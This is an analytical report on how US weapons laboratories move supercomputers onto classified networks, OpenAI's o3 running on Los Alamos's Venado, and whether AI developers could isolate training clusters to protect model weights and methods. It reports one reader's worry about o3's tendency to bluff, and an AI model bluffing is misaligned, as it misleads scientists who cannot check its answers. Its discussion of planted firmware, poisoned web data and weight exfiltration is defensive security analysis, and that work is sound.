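Sandia's next large weapons machine, Cielo, which it bought jointly with Los Alamos, did not continue the switching arrangement, probably for several reasons. The processors in the middle could serve only one side at a time, so unclassified users lost them whenever the weapons program was busy. Sandia also needed two sets of disks and service computers. Later machines had faster networks in which each group of cabinets connects directly to many others, so staff would have had to break many more links to divide one safely.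 Security worries about firmware have also grown. Even a processor without a disk could carry altered firmware from one side to the other whenever the middle section moved.

Sandia's recent machines have mostly been experiments with new kinds of processor. Astra, for example, started on an open network and moved to a restricted one in 2019. Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers* describes a newer system with chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli startup. The system passed general supercomputing tests in 2026, and Sandia was due to decide in the autumn whether to try it on problems that closely resemble weapons work. Sandia's staff are looking at small suppliers because NVIDIA and AMD increasingly design their chips for AI, which doesn't need the high-precision arithmetic that weapons simulations need.

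### Venado's year on the open side

Los Alamos cut the ribbon on Venado on 15 April 2024 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Venado installation opens the door for AI applications at Los Alamos*, 2024). HPE built it with 2,560 NVIDIA "superchips" that each combine an ordinary processor with a GPU, and 920 more that have only ordinary processors. Press reports give its speed as 10 exaflops, but this must refer to the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. On the Top500 list, which ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, it was 19th in summer 2025, far behind El Capitan.

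In Venado's first year, scientists used it for research on new materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, one team worked on a foundation model, a large AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. The model predicted how materials would crack and how long they would last, so some AI development took place on Venado while it was still unclassified.

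Los Alamos National Laboratory (August 2025) said that the plan was "always" to move Venado to a secure network. Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024), published before the OpenAI agreement, gives this some support because it described the machine as serving both public and classified research. But Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that the move cut off a number of research projects. The laboratory may have had a general plan without telling users a date, or some projects may have overrun.

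The exact date of Venado's move is unclear. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the OpenAI agreement on 30 January 2025 and said Venado "will be moved" to a classified network. On 28 August, the laboratory said the move had happened "earlier this year". Vox dates it to August. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory partners with OpenAI to advance national security* (2025), a newsletter item of 11 June, describes the move as upcoming, but it reprints the January text, so it is weak evidence that the move was still to come. Depending on the date, Venado spent between nine and a half and sixteen and a half months on the unclassified side after its ribbon-cutting, compared with up to nine months for El Capitan.

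The main difference between the two machines is therefore how they were used while open, rather than how long they were open. El Capitan's outside users had temporary access to a new weapons computer, and Livermore told them when it would end. Venado had become a working research machine. Livermore's unclassified scientists could also continue their work on Tuolumne, whereas Los Alamos had no similar machine to replace Venado, although its scientists could presumably use other computers. Vox cites the interrupted projects as a big reason for buying new computers.

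### How o3 got there

Under the January agreement, OpenAI was to put o1 or a later model from the same series on Venado. These are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reports that Microsoft would help deploy the model and that scientists at Livermore and Sandia would also be able to use it.

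In May 2025, according to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model with a trillion weights at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive small enough for a briefcase. The guards were there because anyone who copied the drive could run the model without OpenAI's permission.

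If Vox is right about both dates, o3 arrived up to three months before Venado joined the classified network. Researchers doing unclassified work may have used Venado in the meantime, which would have put one of OpenAI's most valuable secrets on a computer that people without clearances could log in to, although ordinary users should not have been able to read the files. Alternatively, staff may have disconnected Venado by May and spent the summer preparing it for weapons work that began in August. El Capitan had a similar gap between its move to the classified network and full production.

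By 28 August, o3 was running on the classified network. Scientists type questions to it from their desks, much as they would with the public version of ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. The laboratory listed plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats among its planned uses.

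### Use of a finished model, not training

OpenAI trained o3 on its own computers, or those of its partners, before anyone took it to New Mexico. When a scientist asks o3 a question, Venado uses the model's weights to calculate an answer but does not change them. The scientist can include a classified document in the question, and the model can use the document for that answer without permanently learning it.

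Training a model is much harder on a computer than running one. Thousands of processors adjust the weights together, often for weeks, and one failure can stop the whole calculation. A laboratory that runs a finished model can put separate copies on small groups of nodes, so if one node fails, only the people using that copy have to wait. Venado's success with o3 is therefore good evidence that an isolated machine can run an advanced model for many users, but weak evidence that it could train one.

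Vox also says that data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is now used to train AI. This may refer to smaller models that the laboratory builds itself. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained o3 further on weapons data. If the laboratory did, the new weights would probably be classified, because they might reproduce parts of the data, and OpenAI could not simply take them back.

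The three laboratories are also working on training their own models. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype for federated learning, a method for training one model on data that stays in several places. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software then collects the three sets of weights, averages them and sends the result back for another round. The laboratories first had to sign an agreement on sharing the weights.

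Siva Rajamanickam, the Sandia researcher who leads the project, said commercial models often answer questions about the laboratories' work poorly because they were not trained on the relevant data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing at ASC's headquarters office, wants a permanent ability to train models on classified data and retrain them regularly. Sandia and Livermore also showed that their chosen training software works well on large numbers of processors, including on El Capitan. It is unclear whether the prototype used classified data.

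### Who controls the weights

Very little is public about who has custody of o3 at Los Alamos. OpenAI's January announcement, *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), does not say who owns the copy, who can read the files, or whether OpenAI can demand that the laboratory delete them. Once the drives had been connected to a classified machine, they would normally count as classified, so retrieving them would be difficult. Destroying them would be simpler, and OpenAI would still have the original.

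According to the announcement, OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and carefully review how the laboratories used the model in nuclear security work. It does not specify whether these researchers can stop a use they object to or see the questions that scientists ask. Microsoft's part in running the system is also unclear.

OpenAI kept more control in its early 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI provides its models for classified work only through the cloud. It manages the safety software around them and can update its classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI argued that its limits were easier to enforce because it had not handed over the models to run elsewhere. By that reasoning, it has less control over o3 on Venado,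 where the weights sit on the laboratory's own computer. The cleared researchers may make up for some of the lost control, but the public descriptions are too short to tell.

Isolation also makes updates harder. Vox describes the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI cannot replace a model there as it does for its ordinary customers. Someone has to bring in each new version, and laboratory staff presumably have to approve and test it. Until then, users are left with the old version's faults. The AI safety researcher van der Weij posted extracts from the article in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, where one reader worried mainly about o3's tendency to bluff and hoped the laboratories used it only where they could check its answers. Weapons scientists can check a suggested calculation against other codes, but not against a new nuclear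 test.

OpenAI has released newer models since, but Vox still mentioned only o3 in April 2026. Los Alamos may have installed a later model without announcing it. The software around the models has also developed. NVIDIA reports that Venado runs URSA, a Los Alamos system of AI agents that can propose hypotheses, plan experiments, start simulations and analyse the results. NVIDIA does not identify the model the agents use there.

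### Mission and Vision

In October 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced two more machines from HPE and NVIDIA. Mission will run "exclusively in the classified space" and replace Crossroads. Vision will be available for unclassified work, the role Venado had in its first year. The laboratory has since added a third machine, Veritas, for research it funds from its own budget.

| Machine | Side | Main purpose |
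|---|---|---|
| Mission | Classified | Weapons simulation and AI, in place of Crossroads |
| Vision | Open | General science and AI, after Venado's move |
| Veritas | Probably open | The laboratory's own research, and tests of new technology |

Mission and Vision are a pair much as El Capitan and Tuolumne are. They have the same manufacturer, processors and type of network, and the laboratory says their AI capabilities will be similar. NVIDIA expects scientists to try out methods and train models on Vision before moving on to "higher-consequence work", which resembles what Livermore's programmers do on Tuolumne. Without published sizes for both machines, it is unclear whether Vision will be a tenth the size of Mission, like Livermore's latest companion machine, or nearly its equal. By "similar", the laboratory could mean what the machines can do rather than how fast they do it.

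The open users who lost Venado will wait a long time for Vision. In August 2025 the laboratory promised a new machine for basic science in 2026. By October it expected Vision to be operating in 2027, subject to funding from Congress. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) gives the latest schedule, with full deployment of the two machines in 2027 and 2028. That is at least a year and a half, and perhaps three years, after Venado moved.

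Mission will arrive in stages. The first, Starlight, is due in late 2026 and has two racks of NVIDIA's newest GPUs. The laboratory expects each GPU to be more than 12 times as fast for AI as one in Venado. Los Alamos has not said which network Starlight will join first, or whether the rest of Mission will run any unclassified work before weapons scientists take it over. Mission could still have an unclassified period before its "exclusively" classified operation in 2027. Los Alamos would need that period mainly to find faults at full scale, since Vision will be close by for unclassified science.

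## Could an AI training cluster be run open first and isolated later?

An AI developer could copy the weapons laboratories by installing a new training cluster on an ordinary network, letting the manufacturers' engineers debug it with harmless workloads, and isolating it before training a model worth stealing. This would probably expose early hardware faults. It would protect the model's weights better than it would protect the training methods. Repairs would also have to continue after the cluster was isolated, because large clusters break down many times a day throughout training. On the assumptions set out below, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) would lose about 4 percent of its lifetime computing to this plan if the changeover took a month, and about 15 percent if it took six.

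### What others have proposed

Much of the recent work on isolating AI clusters starts from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels. They range from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. At SL5, a developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers, and puts security ahead of keeping the system running. Staff may not connect an outside device to that network, even to debug a critical fault. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that some of the preparation might take years.

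The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), puts an air gap around model development, training and internal use. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", separate networks for the computers that handle the weights directly. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, and programmers may not work there interactively. Programmers normally track down an obscure fault by changing a line, running the program and trying again. In an enclave, every change would have to be tested and signed first, which is a good reason to find the worst faults before the enclave's rules apply.

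The six-month target also implies that a developer could run a cluster at lower security for a while and raise the level later. However, it would have to plan for this when it built the data centre. Thiergart and colleagues warn that facilities and hardware "cannot be retrofitted on short notice". Disconnecting an ordinary data centre from the internet would fall well short of SL5. The rooms also need continuous walls and shielding against radio emissions, and the accelerators need security features that their makers must design in before the chips go to the factory.

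Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, comes closest to a staged plan in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo wants the US government to develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all at once, and to study whether existing data centres could be converted. The first sites would be small pilots that run finished models but don't do pretraining, the long first stage of training. They could also serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out after training to need the highest protection. Developers would then move the model to a secure building, whereas the laboratories keep the machine where it is and change its network. Moving the model is simpler, but by then the weights have spent months on a connected cluster where a thief could have copied them.

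RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also favours running trained models at secure sites. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities and argues that developers could build them today with proven technology. For training, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) at least supports raising security in steps, because it finds that the threat to a training site grows as the models become more capable. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, applies methods from supercomputer security to AI data centres. None of these papers appears to propose debugging a full training cluster on an open network and then sealing it. That plan is an inference from the weapons laboratories' practice.

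### Which secrets exist when

A warhead design exists long before the supercomputer that will simulate it, and the laboratory can keep the design off the machine until after the changeover. An AI cluster, by contrast, produces the weights of a new model itself. The weights usually start as random numbers that are worthless to a thief, which helps the staged plan because a new cluster holds no valuable weights unless somebody puts them there.

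The developer would still have to isolate the cluster before the important training run began, rather than shortly before it ended. Training software regularly saves *checkpoints*, copies of the unfinished model that allow training to resume after a failure. Progress usually slows as training goes on, so a checkpoint stolen two-thirds of the way through could be nearly as useful as the finished model.

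The laboratories' order of events fits well when training starts from an existing model, such as when a developer uses reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with automatic scoring) to improve the model's reasoning. The developer can debug the cluster, isolate it, and only then load the existing weights, much as Livermore does with weapons data.

Training methods are the hardest secret to protect under this plan. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival who stole the latest methods could save years of work, and a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give a method away. If a developer debugs its new cluster with its real training code, and the manufacturers' engineers can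 read that code, the developer exposes some of its most valuable secrets before training begins.

| Secret | When it first exists | How to keep it off the open cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Before the cluster arrives | Debug with public code |
| Private training data | Before the cluster arrives | Use public data until isolation |
| Weights of earlier models | Before the cluster arrives | Load them after isolation |
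| Weights of the new model | During the main training run | Isolate before the run starts |

Debugging with public code is practical. Several companies have published the designs of large models, and a developer could train one of similar size on public text. Livermore did something comparable when it tested El Capitan with three unclassified codes from the weapons program. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that demanding training runs can expose weak chips that would pass the factory's stress tests, so the public run has to work the hardware hard. It should also resemble the real workload. If the secret method sends far more data between chips than the public one, the network will be poorly tested when the cluster is isolated.

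The value of this precaution depends on where the developer does its research. If its staff invented the methods on connected computers and discuss them on ordinary laptops, a spy has easier targets than the new cluster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge among staff and systems so that few people or computers hold a complete method. A developer could do this whether or not it isolated anything, and isolating the cluster would not replace it.

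### Faults that continue after isolation

The best-known record of how often a large cluster fails comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and that hardware caused 78 percent of them. Meta still used more than 90 percent of the time for training because its software recovered automatically.

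Newer figures come from two clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster with newer NVIDIA chips. The table compares both with Llama 3, converting the raw counts for Llama 3 and the small cluster into daily rates, with eight GPUs to a server.

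| Training cluster | GPUs | Interruptions or failures per 1,000 servers a day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | 16,384 | 3.8 |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.3 |
| Small cluster with newer chips | 504 | 4.9 |

Meta's failure rate fell by about 40 percent between the two jobs. The small cluster's rate is less certain because it is based on only 17 events and its operators may have counted failures differently. Even so, newer chips have not clearly solved the problem.

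Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Their rate for the smaller job, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, would mean a failure about every 50 minutes at that scale, with eight GPUs per server. Failures may rise faster than cluster size, or the two figures may count different things. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone. If each link lasted five years on average, the first failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come in less than half an hour.

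Only a small part of a cluster's failures would therefore happen during an open period. If a cluster had four open months, one idle month for the changeover and 43 months of isolated training, about one failure in twelve would happen while it was open, assuming a constant failure rate. But a few causes account for many failures, so fixing one cause early can prevent hundreds later. In an earlier version of Meta's job, faulty GPU computation was the most common cause of interruptions. Meta's engineers worked on specific faults and aggressively removed faulty GPUs, and its share of interruptions fell to 7.4 percent.

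GPU memory then became the largest cause, at 22.9 percent. Devices on PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, had caused almost no trouble before but now accounted for 18 percent. Some of these were solid-state drives with a firmware bug that prevented them from saving data. Meta's software could automatically find and remove the affected servers, but a lasting fix for a firmware bug normally comes from the drive's manufacturer. On an isolated cluster, staff would have to describe the fault to the manufacturer without revealing what the cluster was doing, then bring the new firmware in through whatever screening the air gap required.

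*Silent data corruption*, in which a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, is harder to handle. Silent corruption and other numerical errors interrupted the 32,000-GPU job 37 times. Meta's engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, in investigations that took from hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values, and the engineers worked out which server had held them. On a sealed cluster, a manufacturer's engineer would have to see part of the model to help with that kind of search.

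The open months would be a good time to prepare for such faults. Meta has a program that repeats a short training job on one server and compares the results, which should be identical. A developer could check every server this way using a public model. The developer could also rehearse failures by causing them deliberately, as Meta's engineers did about 1,500 times in smaller jobs to test a diagnostic tool. The tool identified the faulty server 97.8 percent of the time.

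Recovery also has to be fast. When one GPU fails in ordinary large-scale training, every GPU stops and goes back to the last checkpoint. At around 100,000 GPUs, recovery takes up to 10 minutes, so with a failure every 18 minutes the cluster trains only 44 percent of the time. Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model, so only the group with the fault restarts while the others continue. They estimate that this raises useful training time to 80 percent. Existing methods work well on smaller clusters. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept 9,600 GPUs training for 97 percent of a three-month job, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

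These results make a sealed cluster look more practical, because software and local staff can deal with most failures without the manufacturer's help. But they probably overstate how practical it would be. Meta and ByteDance could get new firmware or expert advice when they needed it, and an isolated developer would wait longer for both.

### Clusters that keep growing

Livermore received El Capitan over a few months and moved it to a classified network once, but AI developers often add to a cluster while using it for training. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs needs several buildings, and Meta designed its network so it could connect more buildings over time. Such a cluster may never be complete and ready to seal.

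A developer could run each new building as a separate open cluster for a few months, isolate it, and then connect it to the rest. This would expose bad chips and cables in the new building, but not the faults that appear only when all the buildings work together. For example, Meta's software took 17 seconds to set up connections between 16,000 GPUs, but about 200 seconds for 98,000. Messages between buildings also took about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. The older buildings would already hold valuable weights, so the developer could not reopen them for a joint test with the manufacturers and would have to run the first test of the enlarged cluster behind the air gap.

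The draft SL5 standard could rule out some of these expansions. It confines each Weight Enclave to a single physical facility and forbids network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make training across several sites impossible, and speculate about combining the sites' results once a day, whereas Meta's GPUs combine theirs about every 20 seconds. Several buildings on one guarded campus might count as a single facility, but the draft does not specify this.

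Repairs raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because a sealed cluster needs a steady supply of new GPUs, drives and cables that have never been through an open period. Staff would need a separate place to inspect and test these parts before installing them.

### What the open months would cost

The cost of the plan depends mainly on how long the changeover leaves the cluster idle and how useful the cluster is before it. A simple estimate is:

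**Cost = N × p × (d + (1 − u) × m)**

N is the number of accelerators and p is the price of one accelerator for a month. The cluster runs in the open for m months, then sits idle for d months during the changeover. The developer values a share u of the computing done in the open months, ranging from 0 if those months are a complete loss to 1 if nothing is lost.

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, priced at $2 an hour each, or $1,460 a month, with a working life of 48 months. The cluster runs open for four months, with the developer valuing three-quarters of that computing, and then stands idle for one month. These figures are all assumptions. The developer loses one month of computing in the changeover and the equivalent of another from the quarter of the open computing it does not value. At $146 million a month for the whole cluster, those two months cost $292 million,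 about 4 percent of the $7 billion the cluster is worth over its life.

The next table varies the length of the changeover and the value of the open months. Six months is roughly the gap Livermore planned between El Capitan's move and production.

| Months idle (d) | Cost if u = 0.75 | Cost if u = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $292 million (4%) | $584 million (8%) |
| 3 | $584 million (8%) | $876 million (13%) |
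| 6 | $1,022 million (15%) | $1,314 million (19%) |

Assuming six idle months is pessimistic, because El Capitan did useful work during its wait. An AI developer with one main training program could probably restart sooner than three laboratories with many weapons codes and a half-yearly schedule.

The assumption that u is 0.75 looks optimistic. If a developer tests the hardware by training a model from public code, it cannot sell that model. It could earn more during the open months by serving customers with models it already runs in other connected data centres, which would expose few new secrets. But each copy of such a model needs only a small group of accelerators, so serving customers would not test the cluster as a whole. The more time the developer spends on proper debugging, the lower u is likely to be.

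The estimate also treats every month as equally valuable. Accelerators lose value as better ones appear, so the months lost at the start are worth more than average. A delay could also let a competitor release a better model first.

Isolating the cluster immediately would also lose computing time, since staff would still have to debug it. In the first example, the open period is worthwhile if it saves the equivalent of more than two months of computing. Suppose that a sealed cluster would deliver half its value until its staff had fixed the early faults. The open period would then be worthwhile if those repairs took more than four months. No published figures show how long they would take on a sealed AI cluster of this size.

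### The case for isolating from the first day

A capable attacker who expected a cluster to be sealed would try hardest to get in beforehand, and might leave altered firmware that survived the changeover and gave them partial control of the sealed cluster. SL5 is meant to withstand an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation. Against such an opponent, four months on an open network, with manufacturers' engineers logging in remotely, is a serious risk.

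The developer might also keep putting off sealing the cluster. Livermore must by law isolate a machine before running weapons calculations on it, but usually no such rule stops an AI company from training its next model on a connected cluster. When the planned date came, sealing the cluster would mean leaving it idle for a month, worth $146 million, while competitors kept training. The company's managers might easily decide to finish one more model first.

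A supporter of the staged plan could reply that a sealed cluster that doesn't work creates its own risks, because its staff would be under pressure to allow a temporary connection or let an engineer bring in a laptop. RAND's rule against connecting outside devices would be much easier to keep if the worst faults were already fixed. Starting in isolation also would not remove the danger of altered hardware.

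This reply is convincing about the need for a debugging period, but less so about the need for an open network. Like a weapons laboratory, the developer could disconnect a new machine from the first day and keep secrets off it for several months while visiting engineers debugged it with public models. The developer would lose remote support and could not use the cluster to serve customers. With no changeover to wait for and a u of 0.25, four such months would cost $438 million, 50% more than the first example. The extra $146 million seems worth spending on a cluster meant to resist the most capable states, although the visiting engineers would still need close supervision.

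In this version, managers could no longer save money by delaying the cluster's isolation, because it would already be disconnected. They would instead be tempted to load the real training code and weights too soon, much as Livermore rushed its Meiko machine into classified work.

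## Could AI developers pair an isolated training cluster with an open one?

An AI developer could also permanently keep two clusters of the same design, as Livermore does with El Capitan and Tuolumne. The larger one would be isolated and train the most valuable models, and the smaller one would stay on an ordinary network. The developer could test software on the smaller cluster and use small runs to forecast some results of large ones. But doing much of its research there would be risky, because small experiments reveal the methods a competitor would most like to steal. The developer would also have to send finished weights out of the isolated cluster to earn money from them, whereas Livermore can keep its weapons data inside for good.

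### How the work would divide

The developer could decide where a task belongs by asking what a thief would gain from copying everything on the open cluster. The table shows one possible way to divide the tasks for a developer that wants to protect both its weights and its methods.

| Task | Cluster | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing drivers, compilers and job schedulers | Open | Manufacturers' engineers can help directly |
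| Collecting public text and removing duplicates | Open | The work needs the internet |
| Small training runs with published methods | Open | A thief would learn little |
| Small training runs with secret methods | Isolated | The results show which methods work |
| Generating training data with an unreleased model | Isolated | The work needs that model's weights |
| The largest training runs and their checkpoints | Isolated | They produce the new weights |

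Data preparation is hard to assign to one cluster because web pages are public but a developer's method of selecting them may be secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include new methods of cleaning and selecting data among the secrets worth protecting. The developer could do routine cleaning on the open cluster, then move the text to the isolated cluster and apply its own filters there.

Someone could also plant text on the web that changes how a model trained on it behaves. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose holding all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing what the software flags. They acknowledge that no available screening is good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Livermore faces less risk from the data it sends to its classified side, because an ordinary simulation code does not learn new behaviour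 from its input.

### Following one change to the training code

Suppose an engineer wants to shorten the pauses during training when GPUs exchange results, by sending numbers with fewer digits. The general idea is public, so she can start on the open cluster. She trains a small public model on a few servers, once with the old code and once with the new, and checks that the model learns equally well both times. Then she runs the new code on the whole open cluster for a day or two to see whether it is faster and whether it hangs. If the network software crashes, she can send the logs straight to its manufacturer.

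A second programmer reviews the change. The team then sends the source code to the staging area, with the exact versions of the libraries it needs. Copying the files over a link like Livermore's would take about 15 minutes, so the checks would probably take most of the time. The checks matter because faults and attacks are hard to catch later. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that machines in a training cluster exchange so much data that inspecting it in transit is less useful, and that an intruder in the management software could spread across the whole cluster.

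On the isolated side, staff rebuild the program and test it with the developer's secret training code. Nobody has run the two together before, so new problems may appear. Under the draft SL5 standard, staff could do this testing on the isolated network but outside the Weight Enclave, the inner network that holds the weights. Authorized staff then sign the program and load it into the enclave. They would probably wait for a planned pause in the main run, restart from the latest checkpoint, and compare the next few hundred steps with the old code's results, ready to switch back to the old code.

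If the change fails only in the enclave, the engineer cannot simply send the log to the manufacturer. Her team has to fix the fault on its own or reproduce it on the open cluster with harmless code, as Livermore's staff tried to do for IBM when Sierra's job scheduler hung.

### What a smaller cluster can predict

Livermore's companions have had between 11 and 25 percent of the peak speed of their classified partners. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the amount of training text. If a developer scales both in proportion, an open cluster with a tenth of the isolated cluster's GPUs can train a model about a third the size, on about a third of the text, in the same time. The next table shows this for three sizes of open cluster. The last column assumes that the isolated cluster has 100,000 GPUs and a failure every 18 minutes,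 as in Salpekar and colleagues' estimate, and that the failure rate is proportional to the number of GPUs.

| Open cluster's share | Gap in computing | Largest model, as a share of the main one | Time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 32% | 3 hours |
| 15% | 6.7 times | 39% | 2 hours |
| 25% | 4 times | 50% | 1.2 hours |

To predict the result of a large run, developers use *scaling laws*, formulas that they fit to the results of many smaller runs. The usual formula predicts the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text:

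**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The developer fits the formula to the small runs to find E, A, B and the two exponents, then uses it to predict the large run's loss from its N and D. With the best balance between N and D, the loss above E shrinks as a power of the computing used. If that power is 0.15, an assumed but realistic value, ten times as much computing reduces the loss above E by about 29 percent.

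These forecasts can work over much larger gaps than the ones in the table. *About Delphi* describes a forecast that Marin, an open research project, registered before training a model with 25 billion weights. The forecast used a three-hundredth of the full run's computing and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss. If a developer ran one-week experiments on a cluster 15 percent the size of its main one, a three-month run on the main cluster would use about 86 times as much computing as each experiment. Marin's result suggests that forecasts can work across that gap, although leading companies train with at least hundreds of times more computing than Marin did.

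A model's abilities are harder to predict. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a formula that forecast benchmark scores for training runs up to 6.7 times larger than those it was based on, which is the gap a 15 percent cluster would leave. The average error was under three percentage points. However, the formula used only runs that scored at least five points above random guessing, so it is little help in predicting abilities that small models lack. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on some tasks stops improving or gets worse as models grow, while the overall loss keeps falling smoothly.

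Small runs can also mislead researchers who do too few of them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with between 4 million and 268 million weights, using many combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. They found no scaling law when they used four combinations at each size, but could fit an accurate one with 256. The smallest models were the most sensitive to their settings. Only 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

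Such mistakes have been expensive. A well-known 2020 study concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data, and companies built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that mostly distort small runs. Lourie and colleagues trained each of their smallest models in under an hour on one GPU, so the remedy needs little hardware. But they warn that small errors add up when researchers extend a formula far beyond their data.

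Even an accurate forecast holds only if the large run goes smoothly. When Google trained its PaLM models in 2022, the largest model's loss spiked on about 20 occasions. Each time, Google's engineers had to return to an earlier checkpoint and skip some of the data. The next largest model, which used roughly a ninth as much computing, had no such spikes. Developers using a cluster 10 to 25 percent of the full size could have missed this problem entirely. They would also miss some of the delays that Meta found when it connected nearly 100,000 GPUs, and they would test recovery software less severely, because failures would be hours apart.

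### Small experiments may hold the best secrets

An AI researcher who tests a new training method on a small model may reveal the whole discovery, whereas a weapons programmer can test a code on an unclassified problem without revealing anything about a real warhead. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain, while a stolen method can be used to improve many later models. Leading developers rely on experiments to find these methods. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that before a long training run "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

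Experiments and other preparation also use most of the computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024. For two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the estimates were 12.3 and 22.6 percent in slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released.

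If a developer isolated only its final runs, the open cluster would therefore need to be about three to nine times the size of the isolated one, the reverse of Livermore's arrangement. An open cluster a tenth to a quarter the size of the isolated one could hold only about a tenth to a quarter of the other work. These figures compare spending, and Denain and Wu note that research tends to use GPUs less efficiently than final training. But the proportions would have to change a lot before a small open cluster could hold most of the research.

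Thiergart and colleagues avoid the problem by putting research inside the air gap. Researchers run experiments on the isolated network but outside the enclaves, and can test code there that has not had full human review. An open companion cluster would then mainly be used to test hardware and public software.

A developer could instead accept weaker protection for its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that guards its weights at the fourth of their five security levels but its methods only at the second. This would let research continue on connected machines. How much the company would lose depends on who steals its methods. A thief without many GPUs and skilled engineers could sell a training method but would have little direct use for it. Epoch AI, a research institute, also doubts that copying lets companies with little computing power catch up, and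 notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still have to spend heavily on experiments. A state with large clusters would be a more serious threat.

### Finished weights have to leave again

Model weights would fail Livermore's text-only review, so an AI developer would need a separate procedure for them. Two authorized people could check that the weights matched the approved model, encrypt them, and send them under guard to the computers that serve customers. OpenAI's representative similarly carried o3 to Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

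Those computers would then need nearly the same protection as the training cluster, or a thief would attack them instead. There are many of them to protect. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on running models for customers and $4.1 billion on computing for research and development, so serving customers took about 40 percent of the total. Exported weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them.

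Thiergart and colleagues propose using hardware to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, so that copying the weights would take too long to be practical. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them at 32 kilobytes a second would take about a year. At four bytes per token, or word fragment, the same limit would let the model send out about 8,000 tokens a second, enough for about 270 people to receive answers at 30 tokens a second each.

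A service with a million such users at once would need to send out about 120 megabytes a second, and at that rate the weights could be sent out in a little over two hours. Dividing the users among 100 sites would increase this to nearly ten days, but the developer would have to guard 100 copies of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only when a model is much larger than the output it has to send. They suggest reducing the output, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave.

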